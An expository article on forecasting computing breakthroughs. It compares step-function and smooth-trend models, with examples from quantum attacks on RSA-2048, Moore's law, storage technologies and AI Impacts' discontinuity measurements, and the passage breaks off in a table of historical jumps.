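# Forecasting Computing Breakthroughs: Step Functions and the Counting of Intermediate Scientific Progress

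## Two ways to record progress towards a computing breakthrough

Forecasters of computing technology try to estimate when a machine or algorithm will first do something that none can do yet. This is hard because many such capabilities have no partial version. An attack on an encryption key, for example, either recovers the key or fails, and researchers may work for decades before the first success. Until then, a forecaster can record either the capability itself, which stays at zero, or the preparatory results that bring it nearer. Forecasts based on these two records can differ by decades, and governments and companies use such forecasts to decide how soon to replace systems that a breakthrough would make unsafe.

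Quantum computing is one example. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which are physical systems such as small superconducting circuits, and processes it through operations called gates. A large and reliable enough machine could break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption scheme with 2,048-bit keys. No quantum computer has broken a key of useful size, but the hardware has improved. *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize* (Gidney, 2026) puts the error rate of gates at around 10% in 1996 and around 0.1% thirty years later.

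Two hypothetical forecasters have followed quantum computing since 1996. Each December, the scorekeeper records how many RSA-2048 keys quantum computers have broken, which is always zero. The engineer records error rates, qubit counts and new designs. In January 2020, someone asks both for the probability that a quantum computer will break a key within one year and within ten.

Extending the flat line would put the scorekeeper's estimate at zero for ever. A standard remedy is Laplace's rule of succession, which Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* examines as a way to forecast human-level AI. Davidson imagines a forecaster who is isolated when a field begins and afterwards learns only how much effort goes in each year and that nobody has succeeded. The rule assumes that success has the same unknown chance every year, treats all values of that chance as equally likely at the start,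 and lowers the estimate after each failure. After *n* years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2), and the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 24 years of zeros, the scorekeeper would estimate about a 4% chance for the coming year and 29% for the coming ten.

Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, did the engineer's calculation. They took the record qubit counts and error rates of superconducting machines from 2007 to 2020, assumed both would keep improving exponentially, and estimated when one machine would have enough qubits and low enough error rates to break RSA-2048. Their median date was early 2050, with less than a 5% chance before 2039. So the engineer's answer is close to nothing for the next year and under 5% for the next ten. The engineer would also give about even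 odds that a machine will be able to correct its own errors by early 2030, which the scorekeeper does not record.

Here the forecaster who counted the preparatory work was much more pessimistic than the one who did not. An engineer who lists the finished steps also sees how many remain, so counting them does not necessarily make a forecast optimistic.

Five years later, the scorekeeper has recorded five more zeros, which lower the ten-year forecast only slightly, to 25%. The engineer's forecast may have changed a great deal. *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (2025) converts the published plans of three hardware companies into dates for breaking RSA-2048: 2028, 2033 and 2034. The paper describes the plans as too optimistic, and a company's plan is weaker evidence than a measured trend, so not all of the shift from 2050 should be taken as evidence of progress in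 the machines. But the scorekeeper's method could not register any part of that shift.

Davidson distrusts Laplace's rule because it would give the same probabilities for building a ladder to the moon, and because it implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of any project. Davidson also points out that the engineer, like anyone who maps the steps to a new technology, may be wrong about what the steps are.

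### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example from computing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability metric | A number that records what a technology can do | The largest integer that a quantum computer has factored |
| Step function | A curve that stays flat, jumps to a new level and stays flat again; the time between jumps is the wait | The running count of a server's crashes |
| Underlying variable | A quantity that improves gradually and determines when a capability appears | The error rate of a quantum gate |
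| Threshold | The value an underlying variable must reach before the capability works at all | A gate error rate of about 1%, for the leading method of quantum error correction |
| Intermediate progress | Research results that bring a capability nearer without yet changing its capability metric | A gate that fails once in 1,000 operations where its predecessor failed once in 100 |
| Milestone | A defined intermediate result that anyone can check as reached or not reached | One working error-corrected qubit |
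| Credit | To let intermediate progress change the forecast before the capability exists | Bringing forward the expected date of a broken key because error rates fell |
| Discontinuity | A jump above the earlier trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate | A disk that holds this year what the trend promised for ten years' time |
| Hazard rate | The chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet | 2% a month, if 20 of 1,000 working disks fail in a month |
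| Hindcast | A test in which a forecaster fits a model to early data and judges it on later data that it has not seen | A trend in error rates up to 2018, checked against the machines of 2019 |

Two of these ideas come ready-made from reliability engineering. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards agency, describes the running count of a system's failures as a step function, and defines the hazard rate for parts that fail once and for all. If *F*(*t*) is the chance that the event has happened by time *t*, and *f*(*t*) is the speed at which that chance is rising, the hazard rate is

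*h*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) / (1 − *F*(*t*)).

The division limits the calculation to cases where the event has not yet happened. If *H*(*t*) is the hazard added up over time, then *F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*H*(*t*)). A steady hazard of 4% a year therefore gives a probability of about 33% over ten years. The scorekeeper's figure is slightly lower, at 29%, because under Laplace's rule each further zero lowers the rate.

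The two forecasters disagree about how the hazard rate changes over time. The scorekeeper's rate starts high and falls slowly, while the engineer's is almost zero when the error rate and the number of qubits are far from what the task needs, and rises as they approach it. Machine parts can follow the engineer's pattern too. NIST describes a long period in which the failure rate hardly changes, followed by a period of wear in which it rises. A mechanic who only counts breakdowns learns of the wear when the parts start to fail, but one who measures the parts may learn of it earlier, if the quantity measured is the one that causes the failure.

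### Logarithmic scales and Moore's law

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications rather than the equal additions of an ordinary scale. The step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100, and anything that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line. The best-known such line in computing is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, initially described a faster rate. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) reported that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component had roughly doubled each year to reach 50, and predicted that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew a line through just five points, from 1959 to 1964.

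Whether progress looks like a breakthrough can depend on the scale of the graph. A quantity that doubles every year and ends at 65,000 is at about 3% of its final value five years before the end, and half of the total rise comes in the last year. On a linear scale, this could look like a long standstill followed by a sudden leap, even though the rate of doubling never changed. A logarithmic scale removes this illusion, but it cannot show zero, so a forecaster cannot use it to plot thirty years in which no keys were broken.

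Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the 65,000-fold increase since 1959 into three factors: about 20 from larger chips, about 32 from finer lines, and the remaining 100 or so from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness". Moore thought the cleverness was nearly exhausted, with perhaps another factor of four to come, and therefore lowered the forecast to a doubling every two years. That gives 32-fold growth in a decade, compared with about 1,000-fold at the old rate. The Computer History Museum adds that the prediction became self-fulfilling because the industry set its engineers the job of keeping up with it. This is a reason to be careful about treating the law as proof that technology advances smoothly by itself. The doubling has also become harder to sustain. *Is Moore's law dead?*, from the chip research institute imec, describes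 new ways of printing finer patterns that still allow shrinking, but at much higher cost.

### Shape, process and evidence

Arguments about sudden progress tend to conflate three questions: what shape the record of a capability has, what process produced that shape, and which evidence should change a forecast. People who agree on one can disagree on the others.

Whether progress looks sudden or gradual depends on the metric. A reader of *Measuring Quantum Progress* (2023), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, remarked that a graph of the numbers factored by quantum computers would show sudden jumps, much as a national football team's record would if it listed only the round in which the team left each World Cup. Coaches would want more detail. But a more detailed metric can also have flat stretches. Sevilla and Riedel built an index that estimates how many error-corrected qubits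 a machine could support, and they allowed fractions below one so that existing machines would score above zero. The formula has no value for a machine whose error rate is above the threshold of about 1%, so the index is blank before 2014, even though the error rates of earlier machines could be plotted. To forecast, they had to return to the separate trends in qubits and errors.

A jump in a capability metric is poor evidence that a sudden discovery caused it. The metric can sit at zero and then leap because an underlying variable has crossed a threshold after years of steady improvement. It can also leap because someone had an idea that nobody was close to having the year before, or because a large team worked in secret and then published. AI Impacts' *Description vs simulated prediction* treats how past progress happened as a question in its own right, and notes that large jumps in technological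 metrics did not always come with fundamental scientific breakthroughs.

The evidence a forecaster should use depends more on the process behind the progress than on the shape of its curve. If the breakthrough depends on a variable crossing a threshold, and the forecaster knows roughly where that threshold is, measurements of the variable are useful long before the jump. If the breakthrough depends on one unforeseen idea, those measurements may be of little use, and the scorekeeper's modest method could be the best available. The process matters even when the record is smooth, as it was when Moore revised his forecast. He did better by examining what made up the curve than he would have by simply extending it.

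In *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?*, Gidney (2025) accepts that the factoring record has not moved since 2001 and attributes this to the resources the next step requires. He advises people following the field to watch error correction, particularly whether the codes become more reliable as they grow. Gidney holds that the capability metric is flat because the machines have not yet overcome their errors, and that progress against errors should therefore count. A forecaster can also coherently take the opposite position, believing that the science advances steadily but refusing to count it because nobody knows how much of it the breakthrough needs.

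The capability metric can also rise without any real progress. The QDay Prize offered one bitcoin for the largest key broken on a present-day quantum computer with Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for attacking such keys. The organisers announced that the winner had broken a 15-bit key and called it a 512-fold jump over the previous demonstration. The scorekeeper would have recorded this as a step. But a programmer, Yuval Adam, then replaced the calls to the quantum computer with random numbers and got indistinguishable results. Gidney explains that the method succeeds by luck on small problems, and that the winning entry would have worked equally well in 1996.

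### Preparing too late and too early

MD5 is a hash function, which reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint. Digital signatures cover the fingerprint, so anyone who can make two files with the same one (a collision) can transfer a signature from a harmless file to a harmful one. In 1996 the German cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found a collision in a version of MD5 with an altered starting value. This did not break MD5 itself, but it was clearly intermediate progress, and Dobbertin discussed the function's status in a trade newsletter that summer (*The Status of MD5 After a Recent Attack*, 1996). MD5 itself was broken in 2004. Stevens, in *Counter-cryptanalysis*, dates the first truly convincing attack scenario to 2008, when researchers forged the credentials of an authority that vouches for websites. Microsoft had been moving away from MD5 since at least that year but overlooked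 one licensing service. The makers of Flame, espionage software discovered in 2012, used that service to pass their program off as a Windows update.

The delay had more than one cause. Microsoft knew the danger well by 2008 but did not find every place that used the old function. Such searches take years, which is the best argument for starting them before the capability metric changes.

Starting early also carries a risk, because the replacement may be weaker than the original. HAWK is a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's researchers, working with an AI model, found an attack that significantly weakens it. The attack takes a few hours against a reduced version of the scheme, according to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). No production system was affected,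 but an organisation that had hurried to adopt HAWK would now have to replace its signature scheme a second time.

Data that must stay secret needs new encryption before a breakthrough makes the current kind breakable. The US National Security Agency warned in December 2026 that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. A medical file that must stay private for twenty years is therefore already exposed if someone will be able to decrypt it in fifteen. Officials in the United States and Britain aim to finish switching to quantum-resistant encryption by the start of 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in current cryptography while testing their models and have moved their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, although they see no immediate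 threat to the public, The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

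## Step-function models and how well they forecast

One long-standing theory holds that a technology improves along an S-curve: slowly while engineers master the basic problems, quickly once money and researchers arrive, and slowly again as it nears a limit or firms turn to a successor. In 2005 two marketing researchers, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, compared this theory with the histories of 14 technologies in four markets. According to M'Hamdi and Jeong's *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026), the paths looked more like staircases than a single S-curve, with intervals of limited improvement between the steps.

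The smooth rivals to the staircase are easy to write down. Exponential growth, the form of Moore's law, is

*P*(*t*) = *P*₀e^(*gt*),

where *P* is performance and *g* the growth rate. The logistic function, a common S-curve, adds a ceiling *L*:

*P*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))).

Far below the ceiling, logistic and exponential curves are almost identical. When a logistic technology has reached 10% of its ceiling, an exponential with the same beginning would be at about 11%, a gap easily hidden by the scatter in real data. A forecaster with only early data therefore cannot tell which curve a technology is following. Unlike a step function, both curves also predict some improvement every year.

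### The Step And Wait model

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012) presents a forecasting model called Step And Wait, based on the staircase pattern. Sood, James and colleagues collected data on 26 technologies for lighting, computer storage, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. In each market they chose the measure that mattered most to customers, such as bytes per square inch for storage, and recorded the best value among products on sale each year. Any improvement in that value, however small, counts as a step.

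The model has one part for the size of the steps and another for the waits. Both use the gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities. It has a shape and a scale, and its mean is the two multiplied together. A higher shape means less variation around the mean. For one technology, let *J*ⱼ be the size of step *j*, measured as the rise in the logarithm of performance, and *T*ⱼ the wait before it. Then

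*J*ⱼ ~ Gamma(*M*, *a* · *b*ⱼ)

*T*ⱼ₊₁ ~ Gamma(*K*, *c* · *d*ⱼ).

All technologies share the shapes *M* and *K*. Each technology has its own fixed factors *a* and *c*, so one with a small *a* tends to have small steps and one with a large *c* tends to have long waits. The factors *b* and *d* change over time. Each is an exponential of a weighted sum of covariates, which are outside facts such as the number of competing technologies. The sum for *b* also includes the wait just ended, and the sum for *d* includes the step just taken, so the model allows long waits to go with large steps.

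Nobody observes *a* and *c* directly. The model assumes that 1/*a* varies between technologies according to another gamma distribution, with shape α and scale β, and 1/*c* according to one with shape α′ and scale β′. After *n* steps, the expected size of the next step is

E(*J*ₙ₊₁) = *M* · *b*ₙ₊₁ · (1/β + Σ *J*ⱼ/*b*ⱼ) / (*Mn* + α − 1),

and the expected wait before it is

E(*T*ₙ₊₁) = *K* · *d*ₙ · (1/β′ + Σ *T*ⱼ/*d*ⱼ₋₁) / (*Kn* + α′ − 1).

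Without covariates, every *b* and *d* equals one, and each forecast is a weighted average of this technology's own record and the general pattern across technologies. The weight on the technology's own average step is *Mn*/(*Mn* + α − 1). If *M* were 2 and α were 5, two past steps would give the technology's own record half the weight, and ten would give it 83%. With no past steps, the forecast depends entirely on other technologies, so the model can forecast a product that has only just gone on sale.

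The fitted covariates give a rough picture of which technologies improve fastest. Newer technologies took larger steps after shorter waits, while steps were smaller and waits longer in markets where more technologies competed. Sood and colleagues had hypothesised either that competing technologies divide a fixed supply of money and researchers, which slows each of them, or that competition spurs breakthroughs. The result favours the first hypothesis, but they could not check the explanation directly because their data did not include research spending.

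### Can a step be overdue?

The shape *K* determines how the hazard rate changes during a wait. If *K* is one, the chance of a step is the same every year, no matter how long ago the last one came. If *K* is above one, the chance rises as the wait goes on, so a technology can be overdue. If *K* is below one, the chance falls as the wait goes on.

The published formula for the date of the next step ignores how long the current wait has lasted. It adds the expected wait to the date of the last step, and the expected wait depends only on waits that have ended. If the formula gives six years and seven have passed without a step, the forecast date is already a year in the past. A forecaster could fix this by counting the unfinished wait as evidence. In the simplest case, with *K* equal to one and no covariates, each further year without a step lengthens the expected remaining wait by 1/(*n* +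 α′ − 1) years, because it suggests that the technology is improving more slowly than it had seemed.

Other evidence also gives little support to the idea that a long wait since the last step means another is due. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) examines record-breaking in nine systems, including superconducting materials, AI benchmarks and Formula 1, and counts how many more attempts each new record takes. The waits are heavy-tailed, meaning that most are short but very long ones are far more common than under a bell curve or a single gamma distribution. The probability of a wait of length *w* falls roughly as *w* to a power between −2 and −3. Under this pattern, a long run of attempts without a record is a reason to expect the run to continue.

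Laplace's rule, which the scorekeeper used for quantum computers, gives the same kind of tail. Under that rule, the chance that the first success comes in year *n* is 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)), which for large *n* falls as *n* to the power −2. Step And Wait also produces a power-law tail when the forecaster does not know the technology's pace, since a long wait might mean bad luck or a slow technology. The heavy-tailed result therefore does not refute the model, but it is a reason not to use the model's expected wait as a timetable. Attempts also do not correspond to a fixed number of years, since a field that doubles its efforts gets through the same number of attempts in half the time.

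### A worked example from computer storage

Sood and colleagues estimate a mean step in the natural logarithm of performance of 0.35 every 1.25 years for magnetic storage, and 1.28 every 10.83 years for optical storage. The magnetic step is a 42% improvement, and the optical step multiplies performance by 3.6. Each step function can be compared with a smooth exponential that has the same average growth, starting just after both technologies have taken a step.

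| | Magnetic storage | Optical storage |
|---|---|---|
| Mean step (natural log) | 0.35 | 1.28 |
| Mean wait | 1.25 years | 10.83 years |
| Average growth a year (step ÷ wait) | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Staircase after 10 years | 16-fold | No change |
| Exponential after 10 years | 16-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Staircase after 11 years | 16-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Exponential after 11 years | 22-fold | 3.7-fold |

The choice of model makes little difference for magnetic storage, which improves in eight steps over ten years. The two forecasts never differ by more than one step of 42%. For optical storage, the forecasts differ by a factor of more than three after ten years but almost agree a year later. A company choosing a storage format for the next decade would get very different forecasts from the two models, although both assume the same long-run growth.

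The forecast of no change also looks more certain than it is. Even with an average wait of 10.83 years, the chance of at least one step within ten years would be about 60% if *K* were one and about 55% if *K* were two. A planner should want that probability as well as the single expected path.

Comparing step sizes and the waits between steps can also help when two technologies overtake each other. Liquid-crystal monitors first passed the older cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind again, and took a lasting lead in 2001. Sony kept investing in tubes throughout. Sood and colleagues argue that Sony could have used their model to anticipate the outcome, because liquid-crystal displays took larger steps on average (0.50 against 0.38) after slightly shorter waits. However, these averages include data from the contest itself, so the example illustrates the model but is not a successful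 forecast.

### The five-year hindcast

Sood and colleagues tested the models on the most recent five years of each record, which they had withheld from fitting. They excluded one technology that had only a single observation, leaving 25. For each technology, they fitted the common parameters to the earlier years of the other 24, then combined these with the technology's own earlier steps to make a forecast. They averaged the gap between forecast and outcome over the five years and scored each model by the median across technologies. Because they fitted the logarithm of performance, an error of 0.20 means a miss of about 22%.

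To make the comparison fair, Sood and colleagues required every competing curve to pass through the last known data point. They also wrote new versions of the exponential and S-curve models that could be fitted to all the technologies at once and use covariates. Two of the competing models, Gupta and Tobit II, also produce steps. The Gupta model was originally developed to describe how long shoppers wait between purchases and how much they buy. Tobit II estimates the probability of a step and its size.

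| Model | Assumed path | Median error without covariates | Median error with covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | Steps | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | Flat | 0.24 | – |
| Gupta | Steps | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | S-curve | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Tobit II | Steps | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Exponential | Steady percentage growth | 0.45 | 0.30 |
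| Regression on yearly changes | Irregular | – | 0.55 |

Step And Wait forecast best, both with and without covariates. The "no change" forecast, which just repeats the last known value for five years, came second. The other two step models did worse than "no change", so assuming that progress comes in steps was not enough by itself to beat it.

The lead also depends on the error measure. Sood and colleagues used a second measure that divides each error by the level of performance. On that measure, Step And Wait scored 0.05 without covariates and 0.07 with them, while "no change" scored 0.06. So the covariates improved the model's score on the first measure, but on the second they moved it from slightly better than "no change" to slightly worse.

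Using the median also affects the comparison, because it describes the typical technology and ignores how badly a model does on the hardest ones. The mean of the 25 errors with covariates is 0.41 for Step And Wait, 0.41 for the logistic curve and 0.42 for the exponential, which is practically a tie. Step And Wait had an error of zero, to two decimal places, on five technologies, almost certainly because they did not change and the model predicted no change. It missed LED lighting and laser printers by an average factor of about four, and magneto-optical storage by a factor of five. The other models also missed these badly, and the step model had no advantage on such large errors, which matter most for forecasting breakthroughs.

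### Why "no change" does so well

Eleven of the 25 technologies have mean waits between steps of more than five years, the length of the test. For these, a flat line will often be exactly right for most of the test, while an exponential is slightly wrong every year until a step comes. The flat line makes one large error when the step comes, but the test may end first.

"No change" therefore did well in this hindcast because the horizons were short, and its success does not show that the technologies had stopped improving. A technology growing at a natural-log rate of 0.12 a year gains 13% in one year and 82% in five, but it grows elevenfold in twenty, which is too much for any flat forecast to remain competitive.

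For a capability that is still at zero, the problem is worse. Someone who predicted every January since 1996 that no quantum computer would break an RSA-2048 key that year has been right every time. That record doesn't help identify the year the prediction will fail, which is the only year that matters. A forecaster should judge a method for predicting breakthroughs by the probability it assigned to the jumps, which a median error over a few years without jumps can't measure.

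M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) ran a much larger test of short-run jumps, using 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. For 29 capabilities, such as memory chip speed, they tracked the level reached by only the top 1% of products and counted a rise of at least 26% as an advance. Of 63 episodes of advance, 49 lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79% of the total gain on average.

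The second figure partly follows from the method, because a window chosen for a large advance in its first year will tend to have smaller advances in later years, even if each year's progress is independent of the last. The first figure is more robust, since the share of single-year episodes stayed between 72% and 83% when the researchers varied the minimum size of an advance from about 12% to a doubling.

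M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to predict the next advance in 204 capabilities. Their basic model used only the history of the leading products. A second model added twenty indicators of the wider market, including the number of products and the shares of manufacturers. The additions made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 test years. When the larger model gave a 30–40% chance of an advance, one came only 10% of the time. Tracking more indicators therefore may not help to forecast a jump, because an indicator has to have a real connection with the next advance, and a model with many indicators can easily fit patterns that do not last.

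### Moore's law with error bars

The case for smooth curves is stronger over longer periods. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a version of Moore's law on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to chemicals and Japanese beer. Their model treats progress as a random walk with drift. If *y* is the logarithm of cost, then

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ,

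where μ is the average yearly change (negative for a technology that gets cheaper) and *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K*, which has nothing to do with the *K* of Step And Wait. The usual way to fit Moore's law is to draw a straight line through the logarithms and treat every departure from it as temporary. In the random walk a lucky year is permanent, and the next forecast starts from the new level.

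To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the average change over the past *m* years, multiplies it by τ and adds it to the latest value. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error is

*K*²(τ + τ²/*m*).

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from not knowing the true drift: a small mistake in the yearly rate grows with every year of the forecast, and more past data reduces it. (The formula is slightly larger when the forecaster also has to estimate *K*.)

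This formula also explains why "no change" is hard to beat at short range. Solar panels had a drift of −0.10 and shocks of 0.15. With 33 past changes to learn from, a typical one-year error is about 16% for the trend and 20% for "no change". The two are close because one year's shock is typically bigger than one year's drift. After twenty years, the typical error is a factor of 2.3 for the trend and more than 8 for "no change", because shocks partly cancel one another while the drift keeps adding up.

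Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, starting from every possible past date and using only the previous five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were larger than independent shocks would produce. To match them, the researchers had to assume a correlation of about 0.45 between shocks in neighbouring years, so that a good year tends to follow another good year. Beyond 11 years, progress was somewhat slower than forecast.

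Their main achievement is a believable range of outcomes. For solar panels, the model gave about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be above its 2013 level. A single forecast line cannot show that probability. A forecaster who tests only one technology has too few errors to estimate how wide the range should be.

The test is biased towards trends. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the past would not have known which ones to drop. Their results therefore apply to technologies that keep improving, and do not show how often a promising technology will do so.

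Wright's law, another smooth model, uses experience instead of time to predict cost, which falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, explain why its forecasts often match those of Moore's law. If total production grows by a steady percentage each year, it doubles at regular intervals, so a fixed fall per doubling becomes a fixed fall per year. With a 20% fall per doubling and production growing by 30% a year, cost falls by about 8% a year. The two laws' forecasts differ only when the growth rate of production changes.

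Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, call these two laws the best statistical methods so far for forecasting average global costs. Yet their forecast for wind power departs from a simple exponential. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen, so they expect the total to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. Someone who saw only the total might take this for the top of an S-curve, but the separate costs show that the non-turbine costs are limiting the decline.

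### How steps add up to a smooth curve

Steps and smooth growth can both be accurate descriptions of the same technology. Suppose that performance rises in independent random steps after independent random waits. Over a long period the total gain approaches the average step divided by the average wait, multiplied by the time. The luck in individual steps matters less as their number *N* grows. If the steps and waits are gamma-distributed with shapes *M* and *K*, as in Step And Wait, the typical deviation from the average path, as a share of the total gain, is about

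√((1/*M* + 1/*K*)/*N*).

With both shapes equal to one, this is 50% after eight steps and 14% after a hundred. The individual steps also become harder to see. A sixteenfold improvement in eight steps looks like a staircase, but in a hundred equal steps it would rise by less than 3% at a time and look like a straight line on most graphs.

Complicated products also improve more smoothly because their many parts improve at different times. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, 2009) models a technology as a set of components, each linked to several others. An innovation randomly changes the costs of one linked group, and the designer keeps the change only if the group's total cost falls. Each success is a small jump, but together the jumps produce a regular improvement curve like the one Wright's law describes.

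How a researcher defines a technology matters for the same reason. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) tracks the record performance of a whole field rather than the limits of individual products or generations. It notes that the optical method of printing chips once appeared to level off, but only temporarily. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) reports that Magee and colleagues found strong exponential trends in 28 such fields. A field's performance can keep growing exponentially while each generation follows an S-curve, if a new generation takes over before the old one stops improving.

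*Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) goes further and argues that there are no statistically reliable jumps in performance. In a fast-moving field, missing data can look like a jump. For example, if performance doubles every year and two years are missing, the next data point will be eight times as high as the last. This is a fair objection to isolated stories of sudden leaps, but it is less convincing against Sood and colleagues, who counted a year as flat only when a later source confirmed that nothing had changed, and treated the other gaps as missing. Still, one product type can have a confirmed flat year while the whole field grows exponentially.

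David Rosenthal's *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW* (2013) responds to the Step And Wait (SAW) paper from the perspective of someone who plans long-term archives. His cost models rely on Kryder's law, the equivalent of Moore's law for hard disk density. Rosenthal notes that magnetic disks have by far the shortest waits between steps of the 25 technologies, so their staircase is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Sood and colleagues estimate almost the same growth with both models, at 0.28 a year for the staircase and 0.31 for the exponential.

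Rosenthal's better argument is that what matters to an archive is bytes per dollar, which does not move with the steps in density. In the shop prices Rosenthal collected, the newest drives, with four terabytes, cost 6.7 cents per gigabyte, while three-terabyte drives cost 4.3 cents. When a new generation launches, the density record jumps at once, but the new drives usually start out more expensive per gigabyte than the old ones and get cheaper gradually over the following years. An archivist with a fixed budget therefore needs a different curve from an engineer interested in the largest possible drive.

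The period covered and the quantity measured can matter more than the choice of model. In Farmer and Lafond's 20-year series, the natural log of hard disk cost falls by 0.58 a year, which makes disks about 330 times cheaper over ten years. The two models of Sood and colleagues, whose data on magnetic storage begin with its introduction in 1937, give a 16-fold or 22-fold gain in density over the same length of time.

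### Only products on sale

None of these tests covers the period before a technology reaches the market. Sood and colleagues recorded only commercial products, and they list the lack of data on research spending as a limitation they expect would be worth correcting. M'Hamdi and Jeong used distributors' catalogues, so the indicators that failed in their test described the market rather than laboratory work. Farmer and Lafond used costs and prices. They too expect that data on research and patents would improve the forecasts, which may well be true, but their hindcasts cannot confirm it.

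These records leave out improvements made before commercial production, so a flat stretch does not show that research had stalled. A laboratory might have improved a component every month while the best product on sale did not change, and the data would look the same as if the laboratory had achieved nothing.

Step And Wait's ability to forecast a completely new technology does not solve this problem. The model begins when the technology goes on sale and measures all later performance as a multiple of the first year's. With no past steps to use, it can estimate when the first improvement after the launch will come, but not the launch date. If a machine that breaks RSA-2048 keys went on sale tomorrow, the long fall in gate error rates that made it possible would not appear in the machine's record, even as a step, because its first-day performance would be set to one.

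## Measuring the size of a jump against the earlier trend

A large step can still fit the earlier trend. In optical storage, for example, each big step brought the record roughly to where steady growth would have taken it. To tell whether a step departs from the trend, a forecaster has to compare the new value with the earlier trend extrapolated to the same date.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, made this comparison for dozens of technologies. It wanted to know how often technologies leap ahead of their earlier trend, as a starting point for judging whether AI will. It measured each leap, or discontinuity, in years of progress at the earlier rate.

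### The calculation

The researchers choose a metric, such as the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day, and collect the record values over time. For each new record, they decide whether the earlier ones look more like a straight line or an exponential, and when that trend began. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they then calculate the average progress between the first and last of those earlier records rather than fitting a line through all of them.

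Suppose the last record was *y*₀ in year *t*₀ and the new one is *y*₁ in year *t*₁. If the trend is linear and gains *r* units a year, the discontinuity is

*D* = (*y*₁ − *y*₀)/*r* − (*t*₁ − *t*₀).

If the trend is exponential with growth rate *g*, it is

*D* = ln(*y*₁/*y*₀)/*g* − (*t*₁ − *t*₀).

The first term is the number of years of progress the new record represents, and the second subtracts the years that have passed. This is the same as dividing the excess over the trend by the trend's yearly progress, using logarithms if the trend is exponential.

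For example, imagine that the best memory chip held 1 unit of data in 2000 and 32 units in 2010, doubling every two years, and that a new chip in 2012 holds 2,048. That is 64 times the last record, or six doublings, which would have taken twelve years at the earlier rate. It took two, so the discontinuity is ten years. Someone who instead drew a straight line through the first two records would expect a gain of 3.1 units a year and calculate a discontinuity of 648 years.

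AI Impacts requires at least two earlier records, and with so few the shape of the trend is mostly a guess. Its researchers prefer an exponential when in doubt and a straight line when the records do not curve upwards. The exponential sometimes gives the larger jump. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an independent study of similar questions, puts the fastest journey round the world in 1870 at 740 years ahead of a linear trend and 1,986 years ahead of a logarithmic one.

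AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and large if it is at least a hundred. A researcher also judges whether the discontinuity is robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to stand out. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts does not count either jump as robust, because so little is known about earlier gins that the apparent jumps may just reflect gaps in the data.

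The formulas fail for a capability that has never existed, because a record that has always been zero has no yearly progress to divide by. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats a rise from zero to one as infinitely many years of progress. It sets such cases aside because every metric that starts at zero and later rises must leave zero once. The first broken RSA-2048 key would be such a case. AI Impacts' results therefore apply to technologies that already work to some degree, so a forecaster can use them for gate error rates but not for the number of broken keys.

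### Ten large jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 37 trends, or 38 in the project's final tally. The researchers chose these trends largely because they looked likely to contain jumps. They had gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching the web for pictures of abrupt graphs.

Ten events were robust discontinuities of more than a hundred years, and five more were robust discontinuities of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, often more than a hundred, but the earlier trend was too unclear for this to be remarkable.

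| Event | Metric | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
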